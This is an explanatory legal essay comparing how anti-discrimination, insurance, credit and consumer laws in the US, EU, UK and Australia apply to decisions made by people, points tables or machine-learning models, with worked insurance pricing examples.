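# Non-discrimination and explanation duties that apply whether a person, software or AI makes the decision

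## What does it mean to regulate a decision rather than the technology behind it?

Non-discrimination and explanation duties are legal obligations that firms owe to the people they make decisions about. A non-discrimination duty forbids a firm from treating people worse because of traits such as race or sex, and in some legal systems it also forbids practices that disadvantage one group more than others without good reason. An explanation duty requires the firm to tell people why it refused them or charged them more. These duties are common in insurance, lending, employment and housing, and many predate the commercial use of machine learning. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, dates from 1974. Legislators had loan officers and insurance clerks in mind, but the duties also apply to software because they are worded to cover what a firm does to a person, however it reached the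 decision. Some newer laws apply only if a computer had a part in the decision, and others only if AI did.

An insurer could refuse motor insurance to a 23-year-old delivery driver in three ways. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure people, could read her form, see a speeding conviction and an address in an area with many car thefts, and conclude that the risk is too high. A clerk could add up points from a printed table: four for being under 25, three for the postcode and three for the conviction. The clerk would then refuse her because her total is ten and the insurer turns away anyone with more than eight. Or a machine-learning model, trained on millions of past policies, could predict the cost of her claims from two hundred pieces of data, and the insurer's website would decline her within a second because the prediction is over a limit.

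The applicant faces the same problem whichever method the insurer uses, and it is serious because most countries forbid driving without insurance. The methods are also more alike than they look. According to the 2019 *Snapshot Paper* from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, insurers have long priced risk with algorithms such as generalised linear models, which estimate a weight for each factor and combine the weights into a prediction. Some people already class these as machine learning. A printed points table may simply be one of these models with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so any law that treats tables and models differently has to separate methods that differ only by degree.

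### Three kinds of trigger

A law's trigger is the fact that must be present before the law applies. For an activity-level duty, that fact is something a firm does to a person, such as refusing cover. For example, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, set out in the United States Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) subchapter, a creditor may not discriminate against an applicant "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), which contains the detailed rules, defines a credit transaction as "every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a creditor". Its examples include the information a lender asks for, its investigation procedures, its standards of creditworthiness and the way it collects debts. A scoring model is one way of applying a standard of creditworthiness, so the ban covers the model without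 naming it. The official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) confirms that the Act and the regulation apply to "all methods of credit evaluation".

The duty to notify a rejected borrower works the same way. It applies when a lender takes an "adverse action", which Regulation B defines by its result, such as a refusal to lend substantially the amount requested or the closing of an account. The definition does not depend on how the lender reached the decision.

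US state insurance law, which covers motor insurance, works in much the same way as credit law. State unfair trade practices acts restrict what insurers may do to customers. The insurance lawyers McCullough and Hinds explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* that an insurer must comply with these acts whatever method it used to make or support a decision. The acts therefore apply whether the insurer relied on an underwriter, a points table or a model.

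An automation-triggered law applies only when automated processing made or influenced the decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not cover a refusal that the underwriter decided on her own judgment, but it may well cover the website's instant refusal. Whether a decision made with the points table is solely automated depends on how the insurer uses the table. It is not if a clerk totals the points and has real authority to depart from the result. It is if the insurer puts the same table behind a web form with nobody checking, even though the applicant has the same ten points. Other automation-triggered laws require less automation than Article 22, and their scope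 depends heavily on how large a part the machine must play. Colorado's 2026 law uses the term automated decision-making technology, or ADMT.

AI-triggered laws are also narrower because the system must meet a legal definition of artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. On that wording, the machine-learning model is AI and the underwriter is not. A computerised points table is outside the definition if experienced staff chose the points, but if a statistical analysis of past claims produced them, lawyers could argue either way. Even for AI systems, the Act reserves its heavier obligations for listed "high-risk" uses. The insurance entry on that list concerns life and health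 cover, so those obligations do not apply when a model refuses a driver motor insurance.

### What counts as discrimination

Insurers' business depends on discriminating, in the old sense of telling one risk from another. They do it in underwriting, when they decide whether and on what terms to insure someone, and in rating, when they set the price. An actuary, who estimates what claims will cost, might find that drivers under 25 cost an insurer twice as much as drivers of 50. Evidence that a difference in price or cover reflects a difference in expected cost is called an actuarial justification. US insurance law therefore bans only *unfair* discrimination, which means charging or treating people of similar risk differently, or using a factor that the law prohibits.

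Civil rights law restricts treating people differently because of certain traits, called protected characteristics, and the list of traits varies by statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also covers two grounds that are not personal traits: receiving income from public assistance and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law. It does not cover disability, though US health-care law does.

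*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes two separate problems that US discrimination law has long dealt with. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. If an insurer refuses a driver because of her ethnic origin, that is disparate treatment whether an employee acts on prejudice or a programmer enters ethnicity as a variable. Disparate impact arises from a practice that is neutral on its face. Suppose an insurer refuses everyone in certain postcodes, where 30 per cent of ethnic-minority applicants live but only 10 per cent of other applicants. Minority applicants are then three times as likely to be refused, even though nobody has considered ethnicity. This is disparate impact if the insurer lacks a sufficient justification.

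The rough European equivalents of disparate treatment and disparate impact are direct and indirect discrimination. A US claimant alleging disparate treatment normally has to prove intent to discriminate, while European courts ask on what ground the firm treated the person worse, whatever it intended. Indirect discrimination is an established part of European equality law, but in the United States, whether a claimant can bring a disparate-impact claim depends on the statute and, lately, on the administration. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law-firm summary, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate-impact test from its own version of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026.

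The problem of proxies lies between the two concepts. UK insurers may not base prices on sex or ethnicity, but the *Snapshot Paper* notes that a postcode can signal ethnicity and an occupation can signal sex. Proxy discrimination is the use of a permitted factor whose predictive value comes from such a link. A correlation alone does not establish proxy discrimination. Engine size is associated with the driver's sex, but it also affects the cost of damage in a crash, so insurers have a reason to use it that is unrelated to sex. Insurers often cannot tell whether a factor is a proxy, because finding out would require data on customers' ethnicity that they are reluctant to collect.

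### A rule for flowcharts and AI alike

Most duties that regulate an activity don't mention technology. A 2024 US health-care rule does, to make clear that the duty applies whether or not a tool is automated. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and the rule, at 45 CFR 92.210, applies that ban to "patient care decision support tools". Section 92.4 defines these as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a hospital, health insurer or other covered body uses to support clinical decision-making. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose the broad term because the tools it had in mind ranged from flowcharts and clinical guidelines to complex algorithms, according to Manatt's law-firm summary, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision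 Tools, Including AI*.

In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health-care bodies, HHS's civil rights office wrote that other federal agencies regulate the tools themselves, while it regulates their use in decisions about care and benefits. Although the title refers to AI, the letter's first example is a flowchart for deciding which emergency patients to treat first in a crisis, which may be discriminatory if it screens out disabled people without assessing them individually. Another is an equation for kidney function that a doctor could work out by hand. It gives a different result depending on whether the clinician enters "Black" or "non-Black", and its use has led to fewer referrals of Black patients to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists.

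The rule's general ban took effect in July 2024. Since May 2025, covered bodies have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. What is reasonable depends partly on size, so HHS expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice.

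The rule is still in force, although in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, vacated several other provisions of the same regulation insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the vacated provisions in the Federal Register (2026) on 2 June 2026. The list does not include 92.210 or 92.4, and the department confirmed that the remaining provisions stand. On 23 July 2026, however, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination by bodies that receive federal funds. The change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, points out. But section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain how hard the department would now pursue a hospital over a tool with an unintended racial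 effect.

### Neutral wording, neutral effect and regulation by sector

A technology-neutral rule is one whose wording and application do not depend on a particular technology, but it may still affect some methods of decision-making more than others. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people who make biased decisions may lie about their reasons or not know them, whereas an investigator can change one feature of an applicant, rerun an algorithm and see whether the answer changes. If that is right, the same ban on discrimination is easier to enforce against an insurer's model than against its underwriter. This advantage depends on the firm having kept the model and its training data, and without such safeguards they think detection could become harder than it is now. A duty to explain decisions may instead be harder to meet with a model, since an underwriter can usually give some reason for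 a refusal, while a model with two hundred inputs does not automatically produce one.

The health-care rule is uneven in a different way, because its extra duty to look for risky tools may cover a simple tool but miss a more complex one. That duty applies only to tools with inputs that *measure* race or another listed trait. As worded, it covers the old kidney equation but not a model that infers a patient's race from postcode and spending history without being given it. The general ban still applies to the use of that model.

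Regulation by sector is a separate matter again. Lawyers sometimes speak as if sector law were neutral and general law were about AI, but every combination exists:

| | No particular technology | Particular technology or automation |
|---|---|---|
| **One sector** | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act; state unfair trade practices acts for insurance | Colorado's insurance statute on external data and predictive models; New York's 2024 insurance circular on AI |
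| **Many sectors** | Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 | GDPR Article 22; EU AI Act |

Colorado's statute, in effect since 2021, provides for rules requiring insurers to tell the state how they use outside consumer data, "algorithms and predictive models", and to maintain a process for checking whether these unfairly discriminate. An underwriter who relies only on the application form has nothing to report under the statute. New York's circular, as McCullough and Hinds describe it, requires an insurer to give a specific reason for an adverse underwriting decision if it used a predictive model or outside data to make that decision.

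Many states have combined the two approaches. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by May 2025 twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had taken it up. Most of the bulletin reminds insurers that existing law already binds them. It also adds an expectation specific to AI, that insurers have a written programme for governing AI systems, including those bought from vendors. In 2020, the Texas insurance department had issued a bulletin of under 200 words that only reminded insurers that they answer for the accuracy of the data they use, wherever it comes from. Whether the AI-specific expectation is worth adding is disputed, and insurers' trade groups complain of duplicate and conflicting rules.

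### Where a neutral rule still distinguishes methods

The credit rules apply to every method of evaluating applicants, but they do not treat every method alike. Regulation B divides lenders' methods into two classes. An "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system" must meet four conditions. Its data must come from comparing creditworthy with non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. It must be built and validated by accepted statistical methods, and it must be revalidated periodically and adjusted if its predictions weaken. Any other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system".

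The distinction between validated scoring systems and judgmental ones matters only for how a lender may use an applicant's age, according to the banking compliance site BankersOnline. A lender with a validated scoring system may use age as a predictive factor but may not count old age against applicants of 62 or over. With a judgmental system, it may consider age only to work out something else that bears on repayment, such as how long an applicant will earn a salary before retiring. No scoring system, whatever its quality, may use race, color, religion, national origin or sex, as the Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress, and the general ban on discrimination also bars loan officers from considering them.

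The regulation, then, lets lenders use age more freely in a scoring formula than in a loan officer's judgment. This is probably because a lender can test whether age predicts repayment in a scoring system, while an officer's belief about older borrowers may be only a stereotype.

The distinction between scoring systems and "judgmental" ones also does not depend on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A paper points table counts as a scoring system if it meets the four conditions. A machine-learning model that fails them is "judgmental", even if it involves no human judgment, and lenders may still use it if they follow the stricter rule on age. The same product can even be classified differently for two lenders. A bank that buys a scoring system from a vendor and cannot at first validate it on its own customers must do so once it has enough experience with them. If the system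 then fails the test, it no longer counts as a scoring system for that bank under the Federal Reserve regulation, but its status for other lenders does not change.

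## When is treating insurance customers differently unlawful?

Credit law restricts lenders' use of age and bans their use of sex, but most US states let motor insurers use both. An insurer there may charge a 23-year-old man more than a 50-year-old woman if drivers like him cost more to insure. Competition pushes insurers to draw such distinctions. An insurer that classifies risks well can offer careful drivers a lower price, as Swedloff explains in *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (2020), leaving its rivals with the costlier drivers. Private insurers could not work as they do now if the law banned all price differences, so lawmakers have had to decide which ones to forbid. American states start from the cost of insuring the customer, while European law starts from the trait the insurer used.

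### Like price for like risk

The American standard grew out of a dispute over who should regulate insurers. In 1944 the US Supreme Court held that insurance was interstate commerce, which meant federal antitrust law applied to insurers, including when they set prices together. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left insurance regulation to the states and protected state insurance laws from any federal statute that does not specifically relate to insurance. The Act also suspended the antitrust statutes for insurers until mid-1948, after which they would apply wherever a state had failed to regulate the business itself. The states hurried to legislate, and by 1950 all of them had laws on insurance rates. Most followed model bills from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) and banned rates that were "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory".

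In *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020), Nat Shapo, a lawyer and former insurance regulator, traces the words "unfairly discriminatory" to one of the suspended statutes, the Robinson-Patman Act. That Act limits a seller's freedom to charge buyers different prices for the same goods, but a seller can defend a price difference by showing a difference in cost. According to Shapo, members of Congress refused to exempt insurers from the Act permanently, and state regulators concluded that they needed an equivalent rule to keep the federal government out. He uses this history to argue that the ban on unfair discrimination was always about cost and never about the effect of prices on racial groups. The regulators he quotes from the 1940s do talk about cost, but that does not settle what legislatures ought to forbid now.

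Nevada's statute, which is typical, treats two rates within one class as unfairly discriminatory if the gap between them "clearly fails to reflect equitably" the difference in what the customers are likely to cost. Suppose one driver will probably cost an insurer $600 a year in claims and expenses, and another $900. Charging them $660 and $990 is fair discrimination, since each pays a tenth more than the expected cost. Charging the first driver $990 as well would be unfair, because nothing about the risk explains the extra $330. Even charging both $825 is open to challenge, since the lower-cost driver then pays part of the other's costs. Equal prices can therefore be discriminatory in insurance law, though that would make little sense in most other branches of law.

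To justify a rating factor actuarially, an insurer must show that it correlates with cost, but not that it causes the cost. Florida's insurance commissioner once tried to ban sex, marital status and school grades as motor rating factors, arguing that they do not cause accidents. A Florida appeal court rejected that argument in 1983 and held that the fairest factors were the most actuarially sound ones. The actuarial profession's standard on risk classification likewise does not require an actuary to establish cause and effect. The American Academy of Actuaries has pointed out that even past accidents only identify a group of drivers who are likely to have more, and do not cause the later ones. Insurers would often prefer to measure a cause, such as a young driver's immaturity, but nobody can measure immaturity consistently, so they use age.

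An insurer complies with this cost standard if its prices match the cost of claims, however much more minority drivers pay. Two analyses that compared prices with claims costs reached opposite conclusions. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica reported that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more than the difference in risk could explain. A Missouri insurance department study, which Shapo cites, found that higher claims payments seemed to account entirely for the higher prices in that state's urban areas. ProPublica had also studied other states, so the Missouri findings cannot settle the dispute.

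### Banned factors and the argument over marital status

State legislatures make exceptions to the cost standard when they think using an accurate factor would be socially unacceptable. Bans on using race, religion and national origin are common. Some states also protect victims of domestic violence, and Florida restricts life insurers' use of a customer's foreign travel. Legislatures may ban a factor completely, let insurers use it to set a price but not to refuse cover, or ban it only as the sole reason for a decision, as the NAIC's model law does with the age of a house. An even narrower rule, in a model law on credit scores, bars insurers from counting unpaid medical bills against a customer.

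Banning an accurate factor helps some customers at the expense of others, and this has shaped the argument over marital status for almost fifty years. In the late 1970s an NAIC task force proposed ending the use of sex and marital status in motor rates because it considered correlation alone too weak a reason for treating people differently. NAIC members rejected the proposal in 1979. Maryland's commissioner had objected that it would raise premiums for women and married people without an actuarial reason, which was illegal in Maryland.

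California now proposes to ban motor insurers from using marital status to set prices, a factor its insurance commissioner approved in 1996. In most states, insurers may use any factor that predicts cost unless the law forbids it. California's voters reversed this for motor insurance in 1988 by approving Proposition 103. Under it, prices must depend mainly on the customer's safety record, then on annual mileage, then on years of driving experience. Insurers may use another factor only if the commissioner has approved it by regulation and it has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Using an unapproved factor is unfair discrimination by definition, however well it predicts claims. Only a handful of states, including Massachusetts and Hawaii, have banned the use of marital status, according to a news report republished by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

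Proposition 103 also made insurers subject to the state's general civil rights laws. The main one, the Unruh Civil Rights Act, did not list marital status as a protected characteristic in 1988, but the legislature added it in 2005. A group of unmarried drivers then argued that the 1996 regulation had become unlawful. They said insurers charged unmarried people about $56 to $100 more. They did not dispute that marital status predicted claims, so the cost standard and a civil rights ban were in direct conflict.

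In *Ison v. Lara* (July 2026), the California Court of Appeal ruled against the drivers by two judges to one. All three judges agreed that insurers must obey the Unruh Act, including later amendments to it. But the Act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and the majority held that "law" includes regulations, so the Act gave way to the older and more specific rule on insurance. The dissenting judge would have struck the regulation down. She reasoned that if insurers must obey amendments to the Act, the commissioner cannot keep approving prices that the amended Act forbids. Her reading gives more effect to the voters' decision to apply civil rights law to insurance, but the majority's fits better with earlier cases, in which courts had let specific statutes prevail over the Act.

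Two months after winning the case, Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed to abolish marital status as a rating factor. Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) quotes him as saying that prices should not depend on circumstances that have "nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel". His objection is about what causes losses, since the factor could have been approved only if it was related to them. Florida's commissioner failed with similar reasoning in 1983, but Proposition 103 lets California's commissioner choose the optional factors. California had already removed gender from those factors.

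### Why the EU banned different prices for men and women

Insurers in Europe are generally free to choose their customers and prices, within the limits of anti-discrimination law. The EU-wide limits that apply to insurance cover only sex and ethnicity, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (2024). The EU's directives on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation deal with employment, although many member states' own laws go further.

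The leading case concerned sex discrimination. The Gender Goods and Services Directive of 2004 bans such discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Article 5(1) required member states to ensure that using sex as a factor did not lead to different premiums or benefits in new insurance contracts after 21 December 2007. As an exception, Article 5(2) let states allow proportionate differences if sex was a determining factor in assessing the risk and the insurer had relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data. In effect, states could keep a version of the American cost standard. States that used the exception had to review their decision after five years, but they did not have to end it.

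Belgium used the exception for life insurance. Insurers charged women less for one type of policy, which pays a surviving partner, because women live longer on average and so pay premiums for longer. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 5(2) was valid.

In its March 2011 ruling, the Court of Justice started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination and requires equality between men and women. The Court reasoned that EU lawmakers may choose when to act on that principle, and may phase in a new rule or allow limited exceptions. But once they act, they must pursue their aim coherently. The aim of this Directive was to make premiums the same for both sexes, and an exception with no end date could prevent that from ever happening.

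The Court declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012, despite a serious objection from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments. Equal treatment is a duty to treat comparable people alike, and the Council doubted that men and women were comparable if statistics showed that they presented different risks. The Court replied that whether people are comparable depends on the purpose of the law. Because the Directive's purpose was equal premiums, it was already based on the premise that men and women were in comparable positions.

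The Court rejected the exception because it was open-ended, which conflicted with the Directive's purpose, so a temporary exception might have survived. The Court did not dispute the statistics, but its adviser in the case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, addressed them more directly. She argued that insurers used sex as a convenient stand-in for things that are harder to measure, such as diet, work and driving habits, and that convenience could not justify relying on a trait that nobody chooses. A statistical link between race and life expectancy, she argued, would likewise not make race an acceptable rating factor.

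Her argument has a weak point, because insurers also use age as a stand-in and most legal systems let them. One possible answer is that everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, so a person who pays more when young may pay less later, whereas sex-based pricing does not even out over a lifetime. The American cost standard treats two people as alike if their expected costs are the same, while the European Directive, as the Court read it, treats a man and a woman as alike even if their expected costs differ.

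European law more readily allows neutral factors that affect one group more. An insurer can defend indirect discrimination with an "objective justification", which requires a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". For example, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that a surcharge on heavy cars can be justified for the same reason as one on engine size, even if men pay it more often. Judges accept many aims as legitimate, but necessity is harder to show because the insurer must choose the least intrusive form of differentiation and avoid disproportionate harm to the protected group. A factor's accuracy is therefore important evidence, but it is not decisive.

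### Exceptions in Great Britain and Australia

Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses to discriminate when they provide services, but it has separate exceptions for insurers. The disability exception lets an insurer treat a customer differently if it uses information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely, and if the treatment itself is reasonable. To charge a customer more for having epilepsy, a travel insurer would need medical or claims evidence about epilepsy, and the surcharge would have to be reasonable in light of that evidence.

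The exception for age is much wider, since it covers anything done in connection with a financial service. An insurer that considers age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a reasonable source, but it does not also have to show that the treatment is reasonable. The exception for sex now covers only contracts made before the date set in the *Test-Achats* ruling. There is no equivalent exception for race, so an insurer could not lawfully price by ethnicity even with flawless data. The Act protects marital status in areas such as employment but not in services, so a British motor insurer may price by marital status, a factor that California proposes to ban.

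Australian law also combines general bans with exceptions for insurers, but it specifies in more detail what the insurer must be able to prove. Bednarz and Manwaring (2021), in *Keeping the (Good) Faith*, describe federal exceptions for age, disability and sex. An insurer may treat people differently if it reasonably relies on actuarial or statistical data and the treatment is reasonable given that data and other relevant factors. It may argue that the treatment was reasonable on other grounds only if no such data exists and it could not reasonably obtain any. This second option is not available for sex.

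Australian courts and tribunals have applied the test strictly. In *Ingram v QBE* (2015), a case about travel insurance and mental illness, a Victorian tribunal required the insurer to show that it had known of the evidence and used it when it made its decision. The insurer could not rely on statistics it found later. In *QBE Travel Insurance v Bassanelli* (2004), the Federal Court held that any matter that could rationally bear on reasonableness could count, including what other insurers did. Compliance has still been poor. After *Ingram*, Victoria's human rights commission investigated three insurers with almost 40 per cent of the national travel insurance market and found that they had issued more than 365,000 policies that unlawfully discriminated against people with mental health conditions.

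The rule in *Ingram* could make it hard for insurers that use complex models to rely on the exception. Bednarz and Manwaring argue that if a model finds its own patterns and nobody can say what they are, the insurer has not applied known actuarial or statistical data. The insurer also cannot rely on the second part of the exception unless it first shows that no relevant data was available. An insurer using an opaque model might therefore fall outside both parts, while an underwriter with an old but relevant table of claims could comply. This follows from the wording of a general law that does not mention AI.

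### Proxy discrimination

Even if an insurer stops asking about a banned trait, the ban works less well when other data contains the same information. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz describe this problem in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They call a factor a proxy only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with the protected group. They argue that if a banned trait predicts the outcome and no permitted data measures the underlying cause, a model with enough data will find substitutes for the trait, even if the firm doesn't intend this or know about it.

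Suppose that women cost a motor insurer £400 a year on average and men £600, that half the customers are women, and that the insurer may not use sex to set prices. Leaving expenses and profit aside, it charges everyone £500. The insurer then gives its pricing model data on who holds a certain clothes shop's loyalty card. Ninety per cent of the women have one, and 10 per cent of the men. The card has no effect on anyone's driving, but cardholders cost £420 on average and everyone else £580, because nine in ten cardholders are women. A model built to predict costs accurately will therefore use the card. Women now pay £436 on average and men £564, which restores almost two-thirds of the price difference that the ban removed. Women without a card fare worst, paying £580 each instead of the £400 they would have paid under openly sex-based prices.

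Now suppose that men cost more only because they drive further, and that the insurer also knows everyone's mileage. The card then adds nothing to the model's predictions. Men still pay more on average, but a woman who drives as far as a man pays the same as he does. One reply to Prince and Schwarcz is therefore that better data can remove proxies as well as create them. Bednarz and Manwaring make a similar point about depression. If people with depression have more accidents, a model that includes each driver's accident history may not need signs of depression. Those signs will improve its predictions only if depression predicts claims even among drivers with the same history.

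Prince and Schwarcz's argument allows for this reply, since it covers only traits that the firm cannot replace with a more direct measure. How often firms lack such a measure is a question of fact, and the answer probably varies by type of insurance. Motor insurers can measure mileage and braking, but a life insurer barred from using genetic test results has no comparable option, because the gene itself may cause the illness.

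Shapo objects to the whole concept of proxy discrimination. He wrote in 2020 that state insurance law does not recognise it, and that insurers have no financial motive to sort customers by race when they could sort them by risk. If there had to be a definition, he was willing to accept one drafted by staff at a national body of state insurance legislators, which covered only the *intentional* substitution of a neutral factor for a protected one. That definition would not cover the clothes-shop card, because nobody chose the card in order to charge men more. Shapo's point about motive is a reply to an accusation of bad faith, but Prince and Schwarcz's argument does not depend on bad faith, because they argue that the search for accurate predictions produces the proxy.

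He has a stronger point about accuracy. Cardholders do cost less, so a discount for them passes the cost standard. Whether the discount is still wrong depends on why the law bans using sex. If the purpose is to stop insurers from judging people by their sex, an insurer that does not record sex has arguably complied. If the purpose is to stop one sex from paying more for reasons beyond individual control, the card defeats that purpose. Legislatures seldom say which purpose they intend, but Colorado's 2021 insurance statute is an exception because its test is based on results. Under the statute, insurers' use of outside data and models is unfair discrimination if the harm to a protected group exceeds what the link to insurance costs can reasonably explain.

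Regulators have also tried asking insurers to explain their factors. An NAIC working paper from 2020 advised officials who review pricing models to obtain a "rational explanation" for each variable, meaning a plausible account of how it relates to the risk of loss, in terms an ordinary educated person could follow. The clothes-shop card would probably fail this test. Shapo and Swedloff both criticise tests of this kind. Shapo considers that requiring an explanation amounts to requiring causation, which has no basis in the statutes, and that it leaves too much room for officials' opinions. Swedloff doubts that explanations can work, because a model may draw on thousands of characteristics and any story told about them afterwards would be a rationalisation. He also thinks that lists of banned factors fail against such models, since an algorithm can easily find a combination of permitted factors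 that correlates with a banned one.

Another approach is to look for a substitute with less effect on the protected group. In 2020, the chair of an NAIC group on AI suggested that regulators could challenge insurers to price by the condition of a house's roof or wiring instead of the house's age. Pricing by age can disadvantage minority communities. Shapo objects that such an open-ended power over every accurate factor would make the market unstable. The idea is less radical than he suggests, because European insurers already face a similar question under the requirement of necessity. An insurer needs some information about its customers' ethnicity and a statistical test to find out whether the condition of the roof is the fairer factor.

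### Insurance, anti-discrimination and consumer law compared

A price can be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under another. Consumer law is also relevant because it covers unfair dealing whether or not the customer belongs to a protected group.

| | US state insurance law | General anti-discrimination law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is forbidden** | Price differences that do not reflect expected cost; use of banned factors | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic; in many systems, also neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group | US: unfair or deceptive practices. UK Consumer Duty: failing to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers |
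| **Defence** | Actuarial justification, but not for a factor that is banned outright | Direct: few defences beyond listed exceptions, such as those for age and disability. Indirect: a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means | US unfairness: customers could reasonably have avoided the harm, or the benefits outweigh it. UK: the firm acted reasonably and the price gives fair value |
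| **Who enforces** | State insurance commissioners; customers' right to sue varies | Customers in court; equality bodies and government agencies | US: Federal Trade Commission and state authorities, with limits for insurance. UK: Financial Conduct Authority; customers can complain to an ombudsman |
| **Does intent matter?** | Not under the cost standard; a banned factor usually has to be used as such | Usually for disparate treatment in the US; not for direct or indirect discrimination in Europe | No |

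How well a rule protects customers can depend on who enforces it. An insurance commissioner can examine a whole pricing plan before any customer pays, whereas a customer who sues sees one price and may not know what others paid. But if the commissioner approves a plan that should have failed, customers may have no other remedy. This is unsettled in California, where the state's highest court will decide whether consumers can sue insurers over rates that the commissioner has approved, as Rosenfield (2026) reports in *California Supreme Court to Decide Whether Insurers Can Hide Illegal Overcharges*. Rosenfield wrote Proposition 103 and campaigns for the right to sue. The appeal judges in *Ison* had left open the related question of whether a driver could sue an insurer under the Unruh Act for doing what a regulation allowed.

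UK customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the Financial Conduct Authority can investigate the firm. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act keeps the Federal Trade Commission out of insurance to the extent that states regulate it. American consumers therefore depend mostly on state law, and some states exempt insurers from their general consumer statutes.

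### Customers who rarely switch

Insurers can also set prices by how likely a customer is to leave. Swedloff warns that AI makes this easier, because a model can estimate the likelihood of switching as readily as the risk of a crash. Two drivers might each cost an insurer £400 a year. One compares prices every autumn and pays £450. The other lets the policy renew automatically and, after several years of small increases, pays £650 for the same risk.

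Anti-discrimination law does little to help the second driver, since being loyal or busy is not a protected characteristic. She might argue that the practice is indirect age discrimination because older people switch less often, but in Great Britain the wide exception for age in financial services would probably defeat that claim. American insurance law is better suited to the problem because it requires insurers to charge the same price for the same risk. That standard permits accurate pricing by sex or marital status. But from 2014, regulators in several states, beginning with Maryland, told insurers that charging customers more because they were unlikely to shop around was unfair discrimination under it.

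The UK dealt with loyalty pricing through consumer regulation. Since January 2022, FCA rules have barred insurers from quoting a renewing home or motor customer more than they would quote an equivalent new customer using the same channel. The rule applies whether an employee or a model set the renewal price, and nobody has to prove that the practice harmed a particular group. It bans only one kind of price difference in two markets, while the Consumer Duty and the FCA's fair value rules leave more to judgment.

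Other price differences are harder to classify because they do reflect risk. In a 2018 study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that AI systems can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. Anti-discrimination law does not cover those classes, though treating them worse may still be unfair, for instance if it deepens social inequality. He recommended considering rules sector by sector because AI has too many uses for one set of rules.

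Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius later proposed four signs of possible unfairness in insurance: the customer cannot influence the premium, the factor used to set it seems irrelevant to what she is insuring, the practice widens financial inequality, or it shuts people out of insurance. They do not claim that any of these makes a price unfair in every case. For example, customers cannot change their age, but few people object to age-based pricing in life insurance.

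An insurer might find that people who ask for a motor quote after midnight make more claims, and charge them 10 per cent more. Most American states would accept the surcharge if the data supported it, but California would not, because its commissioner has not approved the factor. A European customer would have no discrimination claim unless the surcharge fell disproportionately on a protected group. The FCA could ask whether the price gave fair value, and the insurer would answer that it matched the expected cost. A night-shift nurse who drives carefully would still pay the surcharge and probably have no legal remedy.

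## How can discrimination by a person or a model be shown?

The nurse who asked for a quote after midnight knows only what one insurer charged her. To show that the surcharge is discriminatory, she would have to find out what other people paid and which protected groups they belong to. The insurer has the prices, but it often has no record of its customers' ethnicity or religion. She would have the same problems whether an underwriter or a model had set the price.

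Disparate treatment sometimes leaves direct evidence, such as an email, or code that reads an ethnicity field. Claimants who allege disparate impact nearly always need statistics, and US courts examine these in a set order.

### Disparity, justification and alternative

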